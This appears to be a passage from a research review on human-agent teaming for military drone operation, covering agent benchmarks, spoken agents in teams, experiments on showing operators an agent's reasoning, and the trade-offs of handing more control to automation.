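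The agent should ask this on the way to the bridge, because the operator may not have 15 seconds to spare once a vehicle appears. The numbers here are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them. A model that is overconfident about its defaults will ask too few questions even if it follows the formula exactly.

### When both sides have to act

In most of these tests, the user only supplies information. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the user some control. An agent helps a customer, played by a language model, whose phone has stopped working. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can look at the phone or turn off airplane mode, so many repairs need both of them.

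In June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. When GPT-4.1 controlled the phone as well as the account, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher, and for o4-mini the difference was 25 points. Barres and colleagues attribute this gap to communication and coordination. But the agents working alone also received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success, which may explain part of the gap. Long repairs were hard with or without a customer. When a customer was involved, agents almost never completed repairs that needed more than seven actions.

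These scores no longer describe the best agents. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 set a new record on the phone tasks in OpenAI's own tests in 2026. The design is still useful because it can separate how well an agent does a job itself from how well it does the job through someone else, much as the pilot agent's scores with software partners and with people did.

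Speech adds difficulties. Barres's company, Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, adapted 278 of its text tasks into phone calls with background noise, accents, poor connections and people talking over each other. Voice agents completed 30% of the tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026), and the best kept 79% of a text agent's ability. If both 2026 figures refer to the same agent, the text agent completed about 85%. Sierra's *τ-Voice* argues for testing speech and task together, since separate tests can miss failures caused by combining them. For instance, an agent that mishears one digit of an account number may follow every later step correctly but use the wrong customer's account.

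Voice agents are improving fast, but all of them still did worse in noise. An order shouted in a helicopter is harder to understand than a phone call from a busy street, so noise could reduce their performance more in military use.

### A spoken partner in a team of three

In *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues put a speaking agent in teams with people. They published the study in July 2026 but ran it in 2024 with GPT-4. Teams had 25 minutes to solve four puzzles and escape from a room. Twenty teams had three students, and 57 had two students and an agent. The agent spoke through a plain computer, an animated character or a lifelike robot, always with the same voice and language model.

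About 85% of the all-human teams escaped, compared with 67% of the mixed teams, but the difference was not statistically robust. Mixed teams were much faster on the first puzzle, a word game, averaging 249 seconds against 400 for the all-human teams, but had no reliable advantage on the other three. Their times also varied more, with some teams very fast and others stuck.

The agent spoke only after a player addressed it, so it could not volunteer a hint when the team was stuck. Similarly, the drone crew's pilot agent often failed to send information before anyone asked. The experiment did not vary when the agent could speak, so it cannot show whether better timing would have helped the slow teams. The speech software marked uncertain words as inaudible instead of guessing, which is worth copying because it gives an agent a reason to ask for a repeat.

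### Fluent speech and overestimation

People usually take fluent speech as a sign of understanding, because a person who can discuss a task easily tends to know something about it. But a language model can give a confident, well-phrased reply to an order it has misread. With the old pilot agent, crewmates could tell from its templated replies that it understood very little.

Some indirect evidence supports this worry. Shaikh and colleagues found that models often generated statements that they understood, while users corrected them more than they would correct a person. Cominelli and colleagues found that people talked to the more lifelike agents more as they would to another person. But 69% of teams escaped with the plain computer, 57% with the animated character and 78% with the robot. Each group had about 20 teams and there was no consistent trend, so these figures do not show that a human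 appearance helps or harms.

Neither study tested fluency itself. In a direct test, two groups of operators would use an agent with the same abilities, but it would speak fluently to one group and in short set phrases to the other. Both groups would predict which orders it would get wrong. If fluency misleads people, the first group should predict fewer errors than occur. The groups might also give different orders, since people who hear set phrases may keep their requests simple. The experimenter would need to include some identical orders for both groups to separate the two effects.

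### Combining speech with maps and fixed commands

Language is good for stating goals and conditions, such as "follow any truck that leaves the bridge, unless it heads for the town", but poor for specifying places and shapes. An operator can draw a search area on a map in a few seconds, whereas describing its edges takes several sentences and leaves room for error. The earlier finding that pairs reached shared understanding more efficiently when both could see the workspace also supports adding a map.

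A display could help with long conversations too. Laban and colleagues tried repeating all the earlier facts in every new message, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65%. A single full recap at the end raised it to 77%, compared with 93% when the model received the complete instruction in one message. A list of current orders on the screen could serve the same purpose, if the agent reads its instructions from the list rather than the conversation. The operator would delete withdrawn orders so that they could not influence the agent later. The operator could also see at once if the agent had added something.

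Urgent commands such as "stop" and "climb" should have fixed meanings and bypass the language model. They then work the same way whatever the operator said earlier, and a button can back them up when noise makes speech unreliable. Barres and colleagues found some related evidence with simulated users, which made errors in 16% of conversations when they had a fixed set of phone controls, compared with 40% and 47% in two other kinds of task where they could only talk. The tasks differed in other ways, and the users were language models, so real operators might not benefit as much.

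None of these experiments compares language with a map or menu on the same task. The best mix of these interfaces probably depends on what else the operator is doing. A pilot flying by hand may prefer to speak even if a map is more precise, while someone at a desk can check the plan on a screen before the drone moves.

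## Experiments on showing operators the agent's state and intentions

An operator can check a drone's plan before it moves only if the screen shows enough of the plan. Transparency is the usual remedy when operators misunderstand an agent or cannot predict it. Most experiments on transparency give people advice that is sometimes wrong and vary how much of the reasoning behind it they can see. People who see more of the reasoning tend to accept more good advice, but they often get no better at catching bad advice. In a recent experiment with Army pilots, the researchers concluded that the extra information does harm, but their figures only partly support that.

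### Three levels of transparency

Experimenters often base their displays on a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. The model has three levels, each meant to support one of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Agent Reasoning Transparency*). Level 1 covers what the agent is trying to do, level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds the results it predicts and how likely they are.

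Suppose that at 14:00 an agent has to send one of two drones to a bridge, and that speed matters most. Its recommendation might look like this at each level:

| Level | What the screen adds | What the operator can now check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intention | "Send Drone 1 to the south bridge. Priority: arrive quickly." | Whether speed is the right priority |
| 2. Reasons | "Drone 1 needs 12 minutes, Drone 2 needs 15. Bad weather on route: none." | Whether the agent used the right facts |
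| 3. Expected result | "Drone 1 arrives at 14:12 with fuel for 40 minutes at the bridge. Chance of arriving by 14:15: 90%." | Whether the result would be good enough |

Suppose the operator's map shows a storm on Drone 1's route that the agent has overlooked. The storm will add five minutes, which makes Drone 2 the better choice. With level 1 alone, the operator would have to redo the whole comparison to find the mistake. Level 2 makes it much easier to find, because its line about the weather contradicts the map. Level 3 adds a precise arrival time that is wrong but looks reassuring. The extra information helps if the operator compares it with the map, but may otherwise mislead.

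Situation awareness is what the operator knows, which can differ from what the agent shows (its transparency). An operator can learn about a storm from a map without the agent's help, or ignore a display that reveals a mistake. Greater awareness does not guarantee a better decision either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

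The National Academies define transparency as a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, which excludes explanations given after the mission. A debriefing can improve the operator's mental model for the next flight, but it comes too late to help with a recommendation made during the mission. Trust, unlike transparency, is an attitude towards the agent. A good display may reduce trust by exposing the agent's mistakes, so higher trust ratings don't prove that a display works.

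### Choosing a vehicle with an imperfect adviser

A group at the University of Western Australia has repeatedly used the same task to test transparency, and designed the displays in consultation with Australian defence scientists. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) describe a recent version in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. On each mission, a student chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle is scored on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. The importance of each score changes from mission to mission. One score might count for 80% of the decision on an easy mission, while two might count for 40% each on a hard one. Rain and other conditions along the route raise or lower the scores.

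A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the student either accepts it or chooses Plan B, usually within about half a minute. The advice was right on 80% of missions in the 2025 experiments. When it was wrong, the Recommender had missed a condition on the route, miscalculated its effect, or both.

With low transparency, the student sees how much weight the Recommender gives to each score. High transparency also shows which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score, and bar graphs of its calculations. A symbol above a bar marks each condition taken into account, next to the amount added or subtracted. If the Recommender did not account for rain, the rain symbol does not appear. Because high transparency adds both reasons and expected results, comparing the two levels cannot show which addition helps.

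The researchers count how often students accept good advice (*H*) and how often they reject bad advice (*R*). Disuse lowers *H*, and misuse lowers *R*. From these they calculate two further measures:

$$d' = z(H) - z(1-R), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(1-R)\right]$$

*z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher *d′* means the student is better at telling good advice from bad. A negative *c* means the student leans towards agreeing, whatever the quality of the advice. A student who accepts 85% of good advice and rejects 72% of bad advice has a *d′* of 1.04 + 0.58, or 1.62, and a *c* of about −0.23.

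Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with low and half with high transparency. The advice was right 75% of the time. For the 64 students who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence, the averages were:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
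| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Sensitivity improved because students accepted more good advice, which raises *d′* even if they reject bad advice no more often. With either display, they followed about seven of every 25 bad recommendations. Their overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86.5%, almost entirely because of less disuse.

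These pairs did better than the Recommender alone, which would have scored 75%. But the students had scored 84% in practice without the Recommender, so its advice may have helped a little with high transparency and not at all with low transparency. This comparison is rough because the practice had only 20 missions and came first.

### Why disuse falls and misuse does not

People are more inclined to reject good advice from an agent that is often wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether transparency could prevent this. They gave 193 people a Recommender that gave correct advice on either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. Half had medium transparency, which included the Recommender's final scores. The rest had high transparency, which also showed how it had calculated those scores.

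With medium transparency, people made significantly poorer use of good advice from the less reliable Recommender, but this difference disappeared with high transparency. High transparency also led to faster correct decisions, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18, and slightly lower reported workload. People still trusted the less reliable Recommender less, which suggests that they could be wary of it in general and still recognise when it was right.

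The benefit of high transparency may be smaller than it looks. Gegoff and colleagues counted a success only if participants both made the right decision about the vehicle and correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the correct vehicle but misjudged the information therefore scored the same as someone who rejected that vehicle. High transparency makes the information easier to check, so some of the improvement may have come from better judgments of its accuracy.

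Misuse did not fall. With high transparency, people rejected 76% of the less reliable Recommender's bad advice but only 65% of the more reliable one's. With medium transparency, they rejected 67% of the more reliable Recommender's bad advice, so the extra detail made little difference. These percentages are less certain than those for good advice, because the more reliable Recommender gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions and recommended the wrong vehicle on only some of them.

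Rejecting bad advice takes more work than accepting good advice. If the recommendation is right, the graph agrees with the map, and a quick look may reassure a doubtful student. To catch a mistake, the student has to notice a missing symbol or redo a sum, and may have to do so while a green border marks the wrong vehicle as better. The designer cannot have the agent list the conditions it missed, because an agent that could list them would already have taken them into account.

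People also have less reason to check the recommendations of a reliable agent. A thorough check would find a mistake on about one mission in three with the less reliable Recommender, but only one in ten with the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants checked less for this reason, but they did not record where participants looked, so they cannot rule out that participants read the graphs carefully and misunderstood them.

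Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled six of the group's experiments. With high transparency, students accepted more good advice, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. They were also more inclined to agree with the advice, and did not reject bad advice more often. The six experiments used the same or very similar tasks, so they are good evidence about that kind of display but weaker evidence about others.

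### Confidence labels and a choice of display

If people check an agent's advice too little, the agent could warn them when the advice is doubtful. In the 2024 study, the other 67 students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was right at those rates. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed or workload.

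The students did use the labels. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its bad advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted only 87% of its good advice, down from 91%, and took longer. They became more sceptical without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that students would check the detailed graphs when the label showed lower confidence, but high transparency did not make the labels more useful.

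An older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft, found that confidence information did reduce misuse. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting it. Rejecting advice that is right 60% of the time would discard more good recommendations than bad ones. Confidence labels may therefore work best when they identify advice that is usually wrong.

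Another idea is to let people choose when to see the details, on the theory that they will read them more carefully if they asked for them. In the first of their two 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let 73 students choose the display on 50 missions, and the students picked high transparency on 39% of them. In the second experiment, 88 students picked it on 43%. The details appeared without delay and added little clutter, yet 33 of the 161 students never asked for them.

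Students in the first experiment asked for more detail on missions they had rated as harder, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40% of missions, compared with 37%). Having the choice did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time. This was a weak test, because high transparency itself did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment. Interrupting missions with a preview, or mixing the two displays, may have kept students in the first experiment from learning to use the graphs.

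### How much reasoning to show

In the vehicle experiments, students only had to judge the advice. Wright and colleagues gave participants more to do. Participants supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle, while also watching camera images for threats and answering questions about the situation. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever the map showed a possible danger ahead, such as fog or an attack. Messages from a commander indicated whether the danger was real or had passed, so participants could work out whether to accept the detour. RoboLeader was right 66% of the time.

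One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a detour. A second group also saw the reason. A third saw the reason and when RoboLeader had received the information, so they could tell how old it was. Sixty people completed the first experiment, in which the map showed dangers only on the current route. In a second experiment, the map also showed dangers on the detour.

In the first experiment, the reasons reduced complacency, which Wright and colleagues measured mainly by how often people accepted bad suggestions. Adding the time brought complacency back and made performance worse. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity. If a warning about fog is 20 minutes old, the fog may have cleared, but participants can't tell from the time alone. A participant who is also watching several cameras may find it easier to accept the suggestion than to work out what the time implies.

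In the second experiment, where operators could see the dangers on both routes, the reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. A reason adds less when operators can already judge both options from the map. The added time again seemed to encourage complacency.

The first experiment shows that transparency can reduce misuse, at least in some conditions. RoboLeader's reasons may have been easier to check than the Recommender's calculations. If RoboLeader suggested a detour because of fog when the commander had just reported that the fog was gone, the contradiction was obvious, whereas a missing rain symbol is much easier to overlook. RoboLeader was also wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile. The experiment varied neither factor, so this explanation is untested.

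### What the reviews conclude

Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 studies of how transparency affects situation awareness, workload and performance. Tatasciore and colleagues cite this review, among others, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. But the review is narrative and does not calculate an average effect.

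Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined the results of ten comparable studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi (2023) explains why so few studies were comparable in the slides for a talk, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She had found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but they differed widely in what they disclosed about the automation, so the main comparison was between a display and the same display with one more type of this information.

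A small average benefit could go undetected in ten varied studies, as could a mixture of benefits and harms that cancel out, so this result does not show that transparency has no effect. Rajabiyazdi tried to find out where transparency helps by grouping the studies by the number of tasks and the skill they required. Eight of the ten fell into one skill group, which left too few in the others to compare usefully. She had also not yet checked for publication bias, which could make the published average too favourable.

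The Australian group's pooled gain is compatible with this. The group tested similar displays on similar tasks, and high transparency added several types of information at once. The graphs also contained the facts students needed to judge the advice, whereas the displays covered by Rajabiyazdi's average may have been less relevant to the decision. Designers can therefore expect some displays to help, but cannot assume that a new one will help just because it discloses more.

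### Army pilots with four tasks at once

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) report in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that a transparent display increased pilots' workload and reduced their situation awareness. They tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator used a desktop simulator to do four tasks at once: putting out warning lights within five seconds, setting the radio when a message included their callsign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel between tanks.

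Automation could take over any of these tasks and perform it about as well as a novice, with a score of 80% (85% for the joystick task). A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose above one threshold, the system chose a task to automate, and when the estimate fell below a second threshold, the system chose a task to return to the aviator.

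The experiment varied whether handover was voluntary or forced and whether the display was transparent or opaque. In voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handover, the system made the change itself, and the aviator could not reverse it. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload, a forecast for the next five seconds and the thresholds for handover. It also gave aviators some influence over how the system made its choices. With the opaque display, they saw only the switches. Each aviator did a ten-minute session in each of the four conditions, in varying order.

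The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked about each level of situation awareness. They printed the performance scores with a minus sign, so that a higher number would always mean more workload. The table below removes the minus signs, so higher performance scores are better:

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
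| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

These figures do not match the conclusion about workload. Aviators rated their workload about the same in every condition. Vogl and colleagues write that the transparent display made multitasking and monitoring worse, but by their own scoring rule both were better with it. Their overall workload result statistically combines ten measures, and these two differed most between displays. Either the printed scores or the interpretation must be wrong. Until the researchers resolve this, the experiment is not good evidence that transparency adds to workload.

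The text and the printed scores also conflict on projection. Vogl and colleagues write that the opaque display improved projection, but the scores are much higher with the transparent display. Perception did not differ reliably between the displays. Comprehension was the only measure that was lower with the transparent display in both the text and the scores, by 0.13 with forced handover and 0.03 with voluntary handover.

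Voluntary handover had a clearer benefit. It raised comprehension by 0.15 with the opaque display and 0.25 with the transparent one, and scores on the radio task were also much higher. However, one comprehension question was about which tasks the system had automated in the previous round. This was easier to answer for aviators who had flipped the switches themselves, so the gain may partly reflect memory of their own actions. Perception scores were somewhat lower with voluntary handover, perhaps because deciding about the switches took attention away from the other tasks.

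Vogl and colleagues also conclude, mainly from eye-tracking, that aviators trusted the system more when handover was voluntary. While the automation managed the fuel, aviators spent 12–14% of their viewing time on that task when handover was voluntary and 18–33% when it was forced. The researchers interpret less watching as more trust. But under forced handover, the system could return the fuel task at any moment, so watching it was also a sensible way to prepare. The aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire hardly differed between conditions.

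The researchers recommend opaque displays and voluntary handover as the default for Army aircraft, with more information available on demand. Voluntary handover is a reasonable recommendation, subject to the doubt about the comprehension questions, but the argument for opaque displays depends on a loss of comprehension that nearly disappeared when the aviators had a choice.

### Why the pilots' results differ from the students'

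If the printed scores are right, the two sets of results conflict less than the Army researchers suggest. The vehicle experiments did not measure situation awareness, and neither group of participants reported a higher workload with the transparent display. The lower comprehension still needs an explanation, and if the printed scores are wrong, so does the harm to multitasking.

Doing several tasks at once may be part of the explanation, since aviators had to look away from something else to read the panel, but it cannot be all of it. An earlier experiment by the Australian group added other tasks to the vehicle choice, and high transparency still made students better at telling good advice from bad, though it did not make up for the harm the extra tasks caused. RoboLeader's reasons also helped people who were watching cameras and answering messages.

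The eye-tracking data give some support to clutter as an explanation. Aviators looked back at the joystick task less often when the extra panel was on the screen, which suggests that the panel drew their attention away. However, they kept the circle on the target just as well. The vehicle experiments also added graphs to the screen, but the student had no competing task while reading them. Putting the panel's information into the existing switches would show whether the problem was the panel's content or the space it took up.

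Expertise seems a weaker explanation, because the aviators were new to this simulator and its automation. Their flying experience gave them no special knowledge of how the system worked, even if experienced pilots might otherwise need less information than students. Results from other experts are mixed. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Tatasciore and colleagues list it with studies of navigation, soldiers and automated driving that generally favour transparency. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary, as the automation became more capable, participants performed worst with more disclosure but had better calibrated trust.

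The content of the displays probably matters most. The students' graphs explained the advice they had to judge. The aviators' panel showed the system's reasons for handing over a task, but not how well the automation was performing it or what was happening in the fuel tanks. Those reasons could help an aviator decide whether to accept a suggested handover. When handover was forced, the aviator had no such decision to make, so reading the panel took time and was of little use. This would explain why comprehension fell mainly in that condition.

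The panel may have been useful under forced handover, because its five-second forecast could warn an aviator that a task was about to be handed over. The theory of how teams coordinate predicts that such notice helps people who have to prepare for what the agent does next. Projection scores were highest in that condition, at 0.72, but one of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which is unrelated to handover. A better test would be to ask aviators which task the system will take or return next, and to measure how quickly they resume a task once it is returned.

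## Experiments on dividing control between operator and agent

Bainbridge's argument implies that automating more of a job will improve results while the automation works but leave the operator less able to step in when it fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. There is strong evidence that automation improves results while it works, but weaker evidence that it makes operators worse at handling failures, especially among professionals. The effect on handling failures also depends a good deal on which decisions the operator still makes.

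### From not acting to a late takeover

Researchers describe an operator who has lost touch with an automated task as "out of the loop". Suppose an agent flies a drone for an hour while its operator plans the next mission. The problem can develop in four steps:

1. The operator stops acting. The agent sets the speed, so the operator has no need to compare the fuel gauge with the distance home.
2. The operator stops attending, and looks at the drone's display only now and then.
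3. The operator no longer knows the drone's state, and has missed that a headwind is using up fuel.
4. The agent fails, and the operator spends 30 seconds working out where the drone is and how far it can fly before deciding what to do.

People often automate a task so that they can do something else, so they may intend to shift their attention away from it. The National Academies committee warns that better displays help only once the operator looks at them. But attention does not always drift. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings on partly automated cars, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

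An operator can also lose track of the situation while watching the display. Endsley and Kiris showed this in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system (a program that reproduces an expert's reasoning) and then making the system fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who follow a program's choices build a weaker picture of the situation than people who make the choices themselves.

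*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment on releasing weapons that fits this explanation. A computer found and identified the target, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release the weapon than when everything was automated. However, responding quickly on a monitoring task is much easier than taking over a failed system.

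The loss of skill that Bainbridge described develops over months or years, so experiments that last a few hours mainly test the loss of awareness and may underestimate the total harm from automation.

### What 18 experiments show together

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing an action after analysing information.

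Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment. They then calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by outcome, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. A value of 1 means that the outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell every time, and 0 means no consistent relationship. These were the averages:

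| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks at the same time | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation stopped and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |

The benefit during normal operation is well supported, since 12 of the 16 experiments found one. It is less certain that more automation worsens performance after a failure. Five of the nine experiments found that it did, three found practically no relationship and one found better performance. Onnasch and colleagues also tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give *p*-values of about 0.06 for performance after a failure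 and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual 5% threshold.

Individual experiments could differ sharply from the average. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people do a control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. More automation was associated with better situation awareness and higher workload, both the opposite of the average results, and had almost no relationship with recovery from failures.

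Onnasch and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that the risk rises sharply when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions. They suggest that choosing an action helps people remember the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them themselves. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that boundary, but only two measured performance after a failure, and members of the same research group ran both. In those two, the average correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. The boundary is plausible, but it needs much more testing before designers rely on it.

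A rank correlation also doesn't measure how large the harm is, which designers need to know. Suppose extra automation saves two minutes on every mission when it works, but each failure wastes three hours more than it would have with less automation. The extra automation then saves time overall only if it fails on fewer than about one mission in 91. Slides from a 2021 National Academies event make the same general point, that using less automation reduces the harm from failures but also the benefits.

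### The challenge from a nuclear plant simulator

Most of the pooled experiments tested students on simplified tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 tested participants other than students, and those four show no clear pattern. During normal operation, performance was better with more automation in one experiment, worse in another and no different in two. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

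Jamieson and Skraaning then tested eight crews of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). A computer system helped the crews carry out test procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was fully manual. During a test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. Later disturbances made the stuck valve dangerous, and the crew had to close a second valve to contain the problem. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault.

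Wickens and three colleagues, including Onnasch and Manzey, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection is that the valve failed, not the system guiding the crew. A system that keeps working could well help people deal with a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning have since explained that the stuck valve kept the system from continuing the procedure, so crews did lose some of its help. Endsley mostly sides with Wickens but thinks the fault was typical of many real automation failures. The failure was still mild, because the system stopped instead of recommending the wrong step.

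The measure of situation awareness is a bigger weakness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been. Wickens and colleagues note that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve kept causing trouble, so the ratings reflected knowledge that crews had been using throughout. Their reply is reasonable, but the ratings still do not show what the crews knew when they had to act.

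Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or performance (*p* = 0.70), which largely answers this objection.

Two other points favour Wickens and colleagues. The experiment did not measure performance during normal operation, so it could test only one side of the trade-off. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, although Jamieson and Skraaning say this could be because the crews were new to the system.

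The nuclear experiment is a good reason for designers not to assume that results from students apply to trained crews. It does not refute the lumberjack effect, because it did not test what happens when the automation itself gives bad guidance. It also tested a crew following a written procedure together, whereas a drone operator often works alone and has to decide quickly.

### Four drones at four levels of autonomy

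In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), each of 41 participants flew five-minute missions with four simulated drones, which navigated by themselves and photographed people on the ground. The team had to label each person as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant chose a road free of enemies for a supply convoy.

Everyone flew one mission at each of four levels:

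- **Manual:** the agent took the photograph, and the participant chose the label.
- **Advice:** the agent suggested a label, but the participant still had to select one from a menu.
- **Consent:** the agent selected the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the agent selected and filed the label, and the participant could change it afterwards.

The name "veto" is misleading for the last level, because participants could not object before the agent acted. The level therefore corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, not level 6.

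The agents missed two targets per mission. They also mislabelled two of the 24 they found, except in the manual missions, where they did no labelling.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | "Veto" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (0–100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
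| Rated effectiveness (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than manual and advice on accuracy, workload and distress, but did not differ significantly from each other. The improvement from advice to consent is surprising because the agent supplied the same label with the same reliability at both levels. With consent, participants no longer had to select the label themselves, and a new target appeared about every 12 seconds, so a small saving on each one could add up. The agent's wording also differed. It said it "thinks" a target is friendly when advising, but that it had "marked" the target when asking for consent. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that "thinks" may have made people doubt the agent.

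People contributed little to the accuracy score. If the score covers all 26 targets, the agents alone would have got 22 right, or 85%. The teams got about 23 right under either consent or veto.

People corrected the agents' mistakes less often as the agents did more, as the out-of-the-loop effect predicts. At the "veto" level, they left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets the agents had missed, even though the agents had left them more time to look. However, each mission had just four mistakes, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much people missed.

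The road-choice numbers are too small to show that the middle levels work best, though Rebensky and colleagues also cite them as evidence for this. Even the largest gap, four wrong choices against none, could easily be due to chance.

Participants rated consent the most effective level, and several liked being involved before the agent's decision became final. Teamwork ratings barely differed, and 10–20% of them were missing, perhaps because the drones did not feel like teammates. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either. The researchers also treated the number of photographs participants took themselves as a sign of distrust, but participants with more free time could take more photographs of a scene without distrusting the agent.

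Requiring the operator's consent seems sensible for this task, mainly because people corrected more errors with little extra workload. But the missions lasted only five minutes. Someone who confirms labels all day might start confirming them without looking, and requiring consent would offer no more protection than letting the agent act alone.

### One mission under consent, veto and full delegation

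The timing of decisions can matter as much as their number. In a similar mission with invented timings, four drones reach a new group of four people every 50 seconds, or 24 people in five minutes. The agents mislabel two of the 24. The operator needs six seconds to judge a photograph and two seconds to click, and always recognises a wrong label after looking. Choosing a road at the end takes ten seconds.

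With consent, the agent files each label only after the operator approves it. With a true veto, it files each label after ten seconds unless the operator objects. With full delegation, the operator spends 20 seconds giving the order. The agents then label everyone and recommend a road for the operator to accept.

| | Consent | Veto within ten seconds | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's decisions | 24 labels and the road | 6 labels and the road | The order and the road |
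| Seconds needed | 24 × 8 + 10 = 202 | 6 × 6 + 10 = 46 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Seconds left out of 300 | 98 | 254 | 270 |
| Wrong labels stopped in time | 2 of 2 | 0.5 of 2, on average | 0 of 2 |

Giving consent takes two-thirds of the operator's time. The operator needs 32 seconds to deal with each group after it appears, which is fast enough for labels but too slow for a drone that must wait for approval to follow a moving truck. An operator who approved all 24 labels without checking them would need only 48 seconds, but would approve both errors.

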